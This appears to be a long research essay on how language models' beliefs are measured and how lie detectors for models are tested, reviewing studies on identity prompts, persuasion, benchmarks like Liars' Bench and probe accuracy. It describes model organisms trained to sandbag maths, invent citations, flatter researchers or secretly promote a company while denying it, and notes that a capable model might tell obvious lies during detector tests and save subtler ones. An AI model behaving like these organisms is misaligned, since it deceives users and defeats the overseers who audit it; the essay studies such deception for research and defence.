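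When a system prompt correctly identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, 94% of its choices favoured GPT over Gemini, by assigning a positive word to GPT or a negative word to Gemini. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, only 0.2% did. Without a system prompt, it showed no clear preference. The effect also appeared in practical judgements. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When identified as ChatGPT, it gave an average rating of 4.77 to a chatbot that ran on GPT and 4.61 to one that ran on Gemini. When identified as Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12.

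Nobody had told GPT-4o to favour anyone, so obedience to an instruction about its name can't easily explain these ratings. Lehr and colleagues think they can rule out role-play as well, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference. In their tests of practical judgements, the share of comparisons favouring the model's assigned side fell only from 65.6% to 64.9%. But the models still had their assigned identities, so a model told it was Gemini could have been playing a Gemini that tries to be fair and fails, as people often do.

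The system prompt may also have created a belief where none existed. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without system prompts, which version of Claude they were. Both readily answered that they were Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model with a firm belief about its identity should have corrected the premise.

A better test for Smith and colleagues' Gemini would withdraw the instruction without telling the model that it is Gemini. A later system message could say that the model may now describe itself however it likes. If it had only been obeying, it could go back to calling itself Gemini, but it would have no reason to if it believed that it was Qwen.

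### What a 54.7% shift counts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied how models' stated beliefs change over a conversation. They asked models a question, had them hold a discussion or read a text, and then asked again. They report that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% after reading political texts. These percentages don't measure how much the models' confidence changed.

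Geng and colleagues told GPT-5 to choose between two opposing statements without hedging. The choices concerned 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questionable requests, such as one for a guide to giving gifts to public officials under an imaginary law. After debating a model that took the opposite side, GPT-5 changed its choice 54.7% of the time. The researchers deliberately used cases on which models disagreed, so the figure doesn't apply to GPT-5's beliefs in general.

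A forced choice can make a small change look large, or hide a large one. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards one statement will switch after a slight nudge, while one whose support falls from 95 to 55 won't switch at all. Geng and colleagues therefore also asked for ratings from 0 to 100. If *y*₀ is the first rating and *y*₁ the second, the shift is

*s*(*y*₁ − *y*₀),

where *s* is 1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above 50. A move from 80 to 50 therefore counts as 30, and a move from 80 to 90 counts as −10. GPT-5's average shift after the debates was 29.2 points.

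That is a large shift, but part of it could be noise. Suppose a model's ratings vary at random between 40 and 80. After an 80, the next rating will probably be lower, and after a 40 it will probably be higher. Both moves count as positive shifts, although the model's view hasn't changed. The percentages have the same problem, since a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time will contradict itself on 32% of pairs of runs, even with no debate in between.

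Grok 4's figure of 27.2% comes from 51 questions about American politics, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. Grok answered the questions, read and summarised one of 14 texts, each cut off at 80,000 words, and then answered again. Geng and colleagues describe these in their abstract as texts from the opposing position, but the figure is an average over all 14, seven conservative and seven progressive. On average, Grok changed about 14 of its 51 choices after reading a text. The share ranged from 14% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* to 51% after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*.

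Conservative texts moved Grok's average rating by 10 to 56 points. No progressive text moved it by more than 1.2 points, yet the progressive texts changed between 14% and 28% of its choices. This suggests that some of those choices were nearly even to begin with, though larger movements in opposite directions could also have cancelled out.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models acted differently. GPT-5's actions switched sides in 40.6% of cases after the debates, and Grok's in 23.3% after reading. But it is often unclear which opinion an action reflects. In one task, the model acts as a border officer who must admit or refuse an applicant with missing documents. A second model counted a refusal as support for stricter immigration controls, although an officer who wanted looser rules might also refuse the applicant.

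Statements and actions sometimes changed at different rates. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated choices but 40% of its actions. If a revised belief had caused both changes, we would expect the two figures to be closer, but the questions differed too much for this to be conclusive.

### Updating on evidence and giving way

People who hear a good argument should sometimes change their minds, and so should models. The standard rule for updating on evidence uses odds. If *H* is a claim and *E* is a new piece of evidence,

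odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × *p*(*E* if *H* is true) ÷ *p*(*E* if *H* is false).

Suppose a model is 95% sure a bridge is open, so the odds that it is closed are 1 to 19. A user then pastes a closure notice, which is 50 times as likely to exist if the bridge is closed. The odds become 50 to 19, so the model should now be about 72% sure the bridge is closed. Pasting the same notice again should not change the odds, and neither should saying that a real friend would agree, since people might say this whether or not the bridge is closed. If the model changes its answer in either case, it has yielded to the user without new evidence.

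Several of the four explanations could account for a model giving way. The model might still believe its first answer and say otherwise to please the user, which would be a lie. It might have had no belief to begin with. Or it might have sincerely changed its mind for a bad reason, in which case its new answer is unreasonable but honest.

Some of Geng and colleagues' results suggest that models weren't only weighing evidence. In a separate set of conversations, one model tried to persuade another using an assigned technique. Arguments based on facts and research changed 72.7% of GPT-5's choices, but naming respected people who held the view changed almost as many (64.4%). With DeepSeek V3.1, naming respected people worked slightly better (42.2% against 37.8%). However, an expert's support can be good evidence, and the persuading model may have made up some of its facts.

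They also removed from the political texts the 200 sentences most closely related to each of ten survey questions. After conservative texts, Grok still changed its choices 90% of the time, as it did with the full texts. Its answer on a policy could evidently change without the passages about that policy. It may have applied the book's general philosophy, which could be reasonable. It may also have continued in the voice of the author it had just summarised, which would be closer to role-play.

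Researchers could distinguish sensible updating from giving in to pressure by varying the quality of an argument while keeping its conclusion the same. A model that updates sensibly should shift its answer more in response to a sound argument than a bad one. Researchers could also follow each argument with an equally good one for the other side, to see whether the model just agrees with the most recent argument.

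### Basic facts under pressure

Unlike moral dilemmas, basic facts leave very little room for reasonable changes of mind. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to make models abandon five of them: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They were looking for core beliefs. A person normally keeps a core belief, such as that she has hands, even when she can't answer a sceptic's objection, because so many of her other beliefs depend on it.

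The pressure took four forms, none of which offered evidence about the fact in dispute. Social pressure appealed to friendship and trust. Sceptical pressure questioned whether a model can know anything, since it learned from text it can't check. The third type used the model's earlier concessions against it, and the fourth criticised how it was arguing instead of what it claimed.

All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns, and social pressure alone was enough. Sokol and colleagues repeated the test with eight models available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some recognised the social pressure and rejected it, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But they too eventually gave way, to scepticism or to criticism of their arguments. Typically, a model first accepted a general point about the limits of its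 knowledge, then treated that point as a reason to doubt the particular fact.

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it either endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement about the fact, and they don't report how often each happened. The difference matters for lying because a model that declines to say what 2 + 2 equals has not asserted anything false. It also affects whether the change was reasonable. A general argument that models can't know anything counts equally against Madrid and Barcelona as the capital of Spain, so it might justify suspending judgement but not answering "Barcelona".

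The method also can't show how often models give way. Sokol and colleagues adapted their prompts until they found a line of pressure that worked, and they counted a success in any of five runs. If a model gives way with probability *q* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵.

The chance of at least one success in five independent runs is 41% if *q* is 0.1 and 97% if *q* is 0.5, so one success in five is unsurprising in either case. Trying different lines of pressure makes a success more likely still. With a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, at least one will succeed 63% of the time. Sokol and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so their five runs were probably close to repeats of one conversation and would give a poor estimate of *q*.

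Sokol and colleagues claim that a model doesn't maintain a fact against every challenge, and one successful sequence of challenges is enough to show this. It doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get the same result. It also doesn't show how much the models improved, since every model in both groups gave way at least once. The newer models held out for more turns, which suggests some improvement, but they faced different sequences of challenges, so the turn counts can't be compared directly.

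It is also unclear what the models were doing when they gave way. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it wrote a lyrical description of a world where the sun circles overhead like a lamp. The description reads a lot like fiction. Sokol and colleagues see it as a sign that the claim was affecting the model's other statements, but they accept that a model reasoning from a supposition could write the same thing. They told the models not to treat the claims as hypothetical and excluded answers that openly did so, but they can't rule out that a model was pretending without saying so.

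A tester might learn more by asking GPT-4o to plan a flight from Chile to Australia, which is a direct trip across the South Pacific on a globe but a extremely long one on the usual flat-Earth map. If the model plans the normal route, it was probably only going along with the user. People also go along with claims they don't believe, sometimes just to end a tiresome conversation, but Sokol and colleagues did not test how people would respond to the same pressure.

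### The same question in a different task

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to change them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied only the task in which a question came up. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no stated task.

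In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were more factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of tasks. They found a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when they only paraphrased the question and 5% when they only changed the temperature.

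The factual traits also differed significantly in 31% of comparisons, against 40% for matters of taste. But a significant difference can be small. Trhlik and colleagues measured the gap in average rank between richer and poorer countries, and across the five settings it varied by about 1.9 places on matters of taste and by only 0.4 on the factual traits.

The second experiment tested which of two outcomes a model preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 50 that included saving lives, receiving money and preventing the model's own shutdown. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

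Trhlik and colleagues also used the choices to score each outcome, with "no change" at zero, and treated the ratio of two scores as an exchange rate. If saving a life scores 6 and receiving a million dollars scores 2, the life is worth three times as much to the model as the money. If the scores are 6 and 4 in another setting, the exchange rate halves to 1.5. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs changed far more, but the extreme figures mean little because a ratio can become enormous when the lower score is close to zero.

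Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of outcomes changed a lot with the setting. Seven of the outcomes were preventing one death, each in a different region of the world. In a school essay, the model ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above six of these seven. In a video script, it ranked it above two, and in the other settings above none.

Lying probably doesn't explain these differences, because the models had no incentive to answer differently in an essay than in a script. They may have had different preferences in different tasks. Or they may have written what they expected the readers or the user to want, as a ghostwriter does, which would be a mild form of role-play. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these possibilities.

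They found that a question with no stated task is also a kind of context. It produced a formal, essay-like style with more hedging than any of the writing tasks. All five models also ranked richer countries higher in this setting than they did on average across the five settings. These results give no reason to treat the answer to the bare question as a model's real preference and the video script as a departure from it, rather than the reverse.

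## How does uncertainty about belief affect tests of lie detectors?

Researchers test a lie detector by running it on statements they have already labelled as lies or as honest, and counting how often it agrees with these ground-truth labels. But a statement is a lie only if the model believed it was false, and researchers are often unsure what the model believed. If a model sincerely changed its mind but its new answer was labelled a lie, the test will count a miss when the detector correctly treats that answer as honest.

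### What wrong labels do to a score

Let *t* be the detector's true hit rate, which is the share of real lies that it flags, and let *f* be its false-alarm rate, the share of honest statements that it flags. Suppose that a share *u* of the statements labelled as lies are not lies. If the detector treats these like any other honest statements, it will flag a share *f* of them, and its measured hit rate will be

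(1 − *u*)*t* + *uf*.

If *u* is 0.3, *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05, the measured hit rate is (0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.68. An excellent detector therefore seems to miss almost a third of lies. A poor detector that actually misses that many would get the same score on a test with perfect labels.

Researchers who knew *u* could work backwards. If *m* is the measured hit rate,

*t* = (*m* − *uf*) ÷ (1 − *u*).

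If a detector's measured hit rate is 0.68, its true hit rate is 0.68 if every label is right, 0.84 if 20% of the labelled lies are not lies, and 0.95 if 30% are not. The share of mislabelled lies can't be above about 34%, because the true hit rate would then exceed 1, but we can't work out the exact share from the measured hit rate alone.

Lies can also be mislabelled as honest. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK in which a church's staff know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks the chatbot about them. The chatbot admitted that there were rodents, but it made up a pest-control firm and said that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled the reply honest because the benchmark checks only whether the model denied what the staff knew. A good detector might flag this reply, and the test would count that as a false alarm. If a tenth of the statements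 labelled honest are lies, the excellent detector's false-alarm rate will appear to be 14% instead of 5%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas that correct for the older test's mistakes, but using them requires knowing how often that test is wrong. Nobody knows how often labels of lies are wrong, because there is no better standard to check them against.

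### Detecting pressure instead of lies

The formula for the measured hit rate assumes that a detector flags mislabelled statements as often as ordinary honest ones. But the mislabelled statements usually come from the same kind of prompt as the real lies, so a detector may flag both. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the equivalent problem in medicine, where a flawed standard can make a new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the standard tend to be wrong about the same patients.

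Suppose every statement labelled a lie comes from a prompt that puts pressure on the model, and every statement labelled honest comes from a prompt that doesn't. A detector that responds only to the pressure would get a perfect score. If 30% of the labelled lies were not lies, the excellent lie detector would score 0.68 on the same test, so researchers would choose the wrong detector. They could expose the mistake by adding honest statements made under the same pressure, because the pressure detector would flag them all as lies.

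Some real detectors appear to do something similar. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones. The researchers inserted replies that gave no answer, and so contained no lie, but the probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

One remedy is to compare truthful and false replies to the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a dataset called DolusChat, which pairs one of each with the same system prompt and user message, so a detector cannot tell them apart from the prompt alone. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, for a DolusChat detector on Llama 3.3 70B. However, an added instruction to deceive had prompted about 96% of the deceptive replies. The detectors separated these from truthful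 replies with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1, but the AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72 for deceptive replies that no instruction had prompted.

The detectors may have responded to the instruction to deceive, or to something about how a model writes when given that instruction. But some of the unprompted falsehoods may have been honest mistakes, which the detectors were right not to flag.

*Position* (2026) tested an influential set of probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probes often raised false alarms when a model played a game of "wrong answers only", spoke as a medieval peasant or translated someone else's deceptive sentence. A translator who accurately translates a lie isn't lying, so the probes were evidently detecting something broader than lying.

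### Ways around the problem, and their limits

Smith and colleagues argue that better prompts won't be enough, because a label of "deceptive" always presupposes a claim about what the model believes. Testers usually establish the belief in one context and assume it persists in another. But a prompt can change a belief, as may have happened when Gemini's system prompt identified it as Qwen.

Smith and colleagues are most interested in strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Some deceptive behaviour isn't strategic, such as an opossum playing dead by instinct. Other cases are harder to classify. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. We could find out more by seeing what the dog does when its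 owner looks sceptical. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, and Smith and colleagues suspect that this is a learned reflex, not an attempt to give Alice a false belief.

Researchers could look for knowing falsehoods and ignore intent, as Cooney's and Hollinsworth's groups both do, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

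Researchers could instead take their labels from the chain of thought. If the model writes there that it will lie, the label is usually correct. But every lie the model doesn't mention in its reasoning will count as honest. A detector that only recognised reasoning about lying would get a perfect score, and the test couldn't show whether it would catch the unmentioned lies.

A third approach is to train a known belief into a model and then train the model to hide it. Smith and colleagues now think researchers have to check a trained-in belief with the same tests as any other, though they had hoped that training it in would settle what the model believed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does but may not change what it believes. Training the model to hide the belief makes the check harder, because asking the model no longer works. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that also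 affect the model's other behaviour.

Some researchers prefer to study falsehoods that nobody deliberately trained models to tell. Casademunt and colleagues chose censored Chinese models partly because models trained to lie may not resemble naturally dishonest ones. But natural behaviour has more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in natural settings. That view is harder to defend now, because Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several incidents from 2026 in which agents tried to mislead people.

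Researchers could also train detectors on simple lies and hope that the detectors work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but nobody can demonstrate it without confirmed examples of strategic deception. A developer would want a demonstration before withdrawing an expensive model because a detector had flagged it.

Smith and colleagues' most original suggestion is a way to test lie detectors without labelling individual statements. Two equally good players of a bluffing game should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector probably works. But in the party game Werewolf, the werewolves have to lie, so a detector could succeed by learning to recognise werewolves rather than lies. Smith and colleagues also found that models struggled to lie in such games without writing out their reasoning, and an opponent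 who could read that reasoning would hardly need a detector.

### To prove a hidden belief is to detect a lie

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several for finding misbehaviour. Testers need to know only whether the model misbehaved, even if the detector responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about belief, such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself to outside computers".

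To test a detector for the strong hope, researchers need a model that says one thing and demonstrably believes another. But demonstrating this is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method has caught. The detector's score may therefore overstate how well it catches the lies that worry people most, which are those no existing method can catch.

Despite the circularity, testers can check a lie detector against evidence that it doesn't see, such as how they trained the model or reasoning that they keep from the detector. Doctors similarly check a blood test against a biopsy, which is also a way of detecting the disease. But a lie that leaves traces in the testers' evidence may also leave more traces elsewhere, which would make it easier to detect than other lies. Cooney and colleagues say that nobody knows how strong this effect is. They add that a capable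 model might recognise a test of lie detectors and tell obvious lies during it, while saving subtler ones for later.

### Liars' Bench

In 2025 Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of lies, including some that models were prompted to tell and some that they were trained to tell. A later lie-detection competition adopted the benchmark's definition of lying. As the research group EleutherAI describes it, testers question a model repeatedly without pressure and treat its consistent answers as its belief, as in MASK. If the model then consistently says the opposite in another setting, they label that response a lie.

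The method also shares MASK's weakness if the new setting changes the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that Liars' Bench counts a model as lying if it believes the opposite of its statement in any context. They count a statement as a lie only if the model knows, in the context where it makes the statement, that the statement is false.

Detectors did badly on Liars' Bench. According to Anthropic, they failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. Cooney and colleagues report that the two main kinds of detector performed close to chance in many settings. These results could mean that the detectors are poor, some of the labels are wrong, or both.

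One of the benchmark's settings, Harm Pressure, uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects such as biology. If a model answers correctly in several harmless phrasings but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie. In an early version, the user said the right answer would help build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. The model may have known the letter was wrong, but it was hardly trying to deceive the user.

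The questions are also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusals to check the answer key, and it flagged problems with 30% of the questions. For Llama 3.3 70B's answers in this setting, the checking model disagreed with the official answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

A response can be correctly labeled a lie even if the answer key is wrong. If Llama firmly believed the official answer and gave another one under pressure, it lied, even if the official answer was false. But faulty questions are much more common among the supposed lies, as we would expect if Llama had no firm belief about many of them and its answer varied. If none of that 34% were lies, a detector with a true hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would have a measured hit rate of only 0.64. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how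 much the errors affect published results.

### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and concluded that the evidence of belief was too weak in all seven to test the strong hope. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these teams said that its models, which were trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

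The developers of three more families tried to rule out memorised responses. For instance, one organism gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. Cooney and colleagues think the organism could still have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret.

The best evidence came from models trained to assume either that the user is a man or that the user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. But in new situations, the version trained to assume a woman treated the user as a man 23% of the time.

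Many existing model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which reports unreliably on itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the unaltered Llama 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, and it made four false admissions, including one to having a hidden objective. If an organism built on Llama denies having a secret, it may not know that it has one.

They therefore built 13 organisms of their own, of seven types, from two versions of Qwen that write out their reasoning. One type makes up academic citations when asked about AI safety, another deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages, and a third flatters anyone who appears to be an Anthropic researcher. All of them deny their behaviour when asked about it.

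To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret and collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then trained Qwen on the answers, including the reasoning, without the system prompt. In the tests, they included a denial as a lie only if the reasoning before it clearly showed the hidden belief.

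The researchers had trained the models to write such reasoning, so the reasoning might itself have been a habit. To check, they tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases on the older Qwen and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, some of them disguised as puzzles. The evidence is weaker for the other four types, which were not tested this way.

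### How the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on prompted lies, using trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. They then tried the detectors on the organisms.

The Apollo probe, which follows Goldowsky-Dill's method, reads the model's activations during its reply. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them when the model answers a question about whether it has just lied. The unrelated-questions detector measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" on each of 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest statements that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

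| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Wrong labels probably can't explain all of this. Suppose the Apollo probe scored 0.85 by catching 75% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. For wrong labels alone to lower the score to 0.52, about 94% of the organisms' supposed lies would have to be honest. A similar calculation for the Did-You-Lie probe gives about half, which is more plausible but still a lot.

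Part of the fall comes from the threshold, the score above which a detector labels a reply a lie. The researchers set it so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. On the organisms, the Apollo probe still scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but the threshold was in the wrong place, so the probe was barely better than guessing at labelling replies as lies or honest answers.

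Detection also depended on the kind of lie. Even when Qwen had no extra training and a system prompt told it to hide its belief about the user's gender, the Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors performed close to chance. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on this version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its difficulties with the trained model organisms probably come from the training.

The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning as well as the reply and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. But the researchers had discarded every lie whose reasoning didn't show the hidden belief, so in effect they had selected lies that such a judge could catch. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't normally reason before it answers, the same judge scored 0.53.

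Cooney and colleagues also corrected the best-known earlier result, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method as described averaged the scores within each reply before setting the threshold, but the released code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies. Correcting the threshold lowered the hit rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake was unrelated to belief, though role-play is also where the labels are most doubtful.

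### Three criteria for belief

In October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results, partly on the same organisms. They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if any one of three conditions holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a program the model has just run.
2. The context contains some pressure to deny the statement, and the model asserts it with high probability after the smallest change that removes the pressure.
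3. The model did well in training on text that it could learn to predict only by internalising the statement.

The second condition is better than starting a new chat because it keeps the rest of the context. But sometimes the pressure is also evidence about the right answer. In one of their tests, a model gave the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, and the researchers then told it that the answer key listed a different one. If the model switches to that answer, it may be lying, or it may reasonably trust the key.

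They partly avoid this problem by also asking whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. The reply "yes" is false even if the model sincerely accepted the key, but it is a lie only if the model knows what it would otherwise have said.

The first condition may fail if the model treats its prompt as fiction. The third is hard to establish because a reflex might predict the training text as well as a belief would.

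Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all of which met the first condition. In a typical transcript, an assistant says something true or false, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the assistant says yes or no. The label depends only on the text, so researchers can use the same transcripts for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but this estimate comes from another model applying a similar definition, so it measures whether they applied the definition correctly, not whether the models believed what was in their contexts.

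### The same denial, true and false

One test used a model organism that promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the organism steers the user towards Bird Labs when asked about chips, and it denies having this goal. The researchers compared these denials with those of a second organism that truthfully denies having the goal, and they removed the reasoning so that no reader could tell which denials were lies. The probe's AUROC was 99.5%. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

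The two organisms have different weights, though, so a probe could in principle detect some other difference between them. This is less likely because the probe also separated the Bird Labs organism's lies about its own goal from its honest denials of other goals, with an AUC of 99.7%. The weights are the same in that comparison, although the questions differ.

The organism doesn't promote Bird Labs when a line in its system prompt says that the user is on the free tier. The probe flagged only 2% of its denials of this goal in that case, compared with 94% when the line said that the user was an enterprise customer, although the weights and the questions were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona believes, correctly, that it has no hidden goal. If so, the organism isn't lying to free users, and an auditor who tested it only as a free user would miss the lies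 it tells enterprise customers.

Bird Labs was the easiest case for the probe. On the seven types of organism from the June study, its AUCs ranged from 63% to 94%. At a threshold allowing at most 2% false alarms, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies across all eight organisms. It worked about as well as a simpler method, which asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards "no". The median AUC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the simpler method.

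### Why the October probes did better

The contrast with the June study is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because Cooney and colleagues' figures of 0.50 to 0.65 are balanced accuracies, which depend on a threshold, while an AUC doesn't. In the closest comparison, on the same types of organism, the Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUC of 0.75 and the October probe 0.94. The October probe was much better on most of them, but slightly worse on the organism that gets maths questions wrong.

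Some of the improvement comes from the probe's design. The June probe read one layer of the model at one token. The October probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on their own data, the median AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Design therefore accounts for somewhere between about half and all of the gap. Any remainder could come from the larger and more varied training data, the choice of honest answers for comparison, or other differences. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated these effects.

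Anthropic notes that earlier failures may also have occurred because researchers trained detectors on lies the tested model hadn't written. The October result counts against this as the main explanation, since almost none of the training transcripts came from the tested models.

### What the labels still assume

Better probes don't remove doubts about whether responses are labeled correctly as lies or honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a model organism's lies only if its reasoning showed its hidden goal. In their main tests, they hid that reasoning from the probe, so the probe couldn't simply detect an admission in it. The tests still leave out lies that the model didn't reason about.

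Their test on censored Chinese models rests on a different assumption, that the models disbelieve their false answers. Another language model rated each answer to a politically sensitive question, and the researchers kept only those rated most deceptive or most truthful, discarding 81% to 92%. For all but the smallest model, the probes separated the two groups with AUCs of at least 98%. The ratings, however, measure only whether an answer is false. The probes had learned from knowing falsehoods on other subjects, so their success is some evidence that the models disbelieve the false answers. But using that success to confirm both the labels and the probes would be circular.

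The probe's AUC was only 63% when the maths organism denied having a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has one when it makes these denials. As support, they report that a second method of reading activations also did worst on this organism. When they put one of its deliberately wrong maths answers earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose to 93%.

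This explanation is plausible, but if researchers can blame the labels whenever a probe fails, no result will count against the probe. The wrong answer makes the test easier in another way, because the denial now contradicts something in the conversation, and the probe was trained on falsehoods of that kind. Just before each denial, the organism wrote in its reasoning that it underperforms at maths. If that reasoning shows belief, which is the assumption behind the labels, the probe missed a real lie.

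Both could be right if the belief depends on the reasoning. While its reasoning was in its context, the organism may have believed that it underperforms. It may have stopped believing this once the researchers removed the reasoning so that the probe could read the denial. They could test this by asking the organism, with and without the reasoning, to predict its score on an English maths exam, with a small reward for accuracy.

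## How firm must a belief be before contradicting it is a lie?

The standard definition of lying treats belief as all or nothing, but people hold many beliefs with some doubt. Suppose a political leader tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it doesn't. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* discusses this case and counts the statement as a lie. Under some other definitions he isn't lying, and under others he might be lying even if he thought his statement was probably true.

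### Degrees of confidence

Let *p* be the statement, and let the speaker's confidence in *p* run from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). If a lie requires outright belief that *p* is false, slight doubt shouldn't rule out a lie, because people are completely certain of very little. But a definition that allows some doubt has to specify how much, and the standard one doesn't. A stricter account, which Marsili criticises in *Lying*, requires the speaker to know that *p* is false. On that account, Ibbieta didn't lie when he told his interrogators that Gris was in the cemetery, because Gris was there and nobody can know that a true statement is false.

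In *Lying and Deception* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Carson loosens the standard condition. He requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false or probably false, and to guarantee its truth to the listener. He also offers a weaker condition, that the speaker does not believe the statement is true, and knows of no decisive reason to prefer either.

Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, objects to both of Carson's conditions. In one example, Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead. Niels thinks there is a 60% chance that it is, but says no. If "probably" means about 75%, Niels doesn't believe that his answer is probably false, so the stronger condition doesn't count it as a lie, even though he said the opposite of what he was inclined to think. The weaker condition does count it as a lie. But it also counts a bluff as a lie. In another example, Nick, a politician,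 tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party, but he has no idea what "LGBT" stands for. His answer doesn't contradict his opinion, because he doesn't have one.

Marsili therefore proposes that a liar must think the statement more likely false than true. Niels meets this condition, but Nick doesn't. Marsili doesn't insist on a boundary at exactly 0.5, since nobody can feel the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 confidence.

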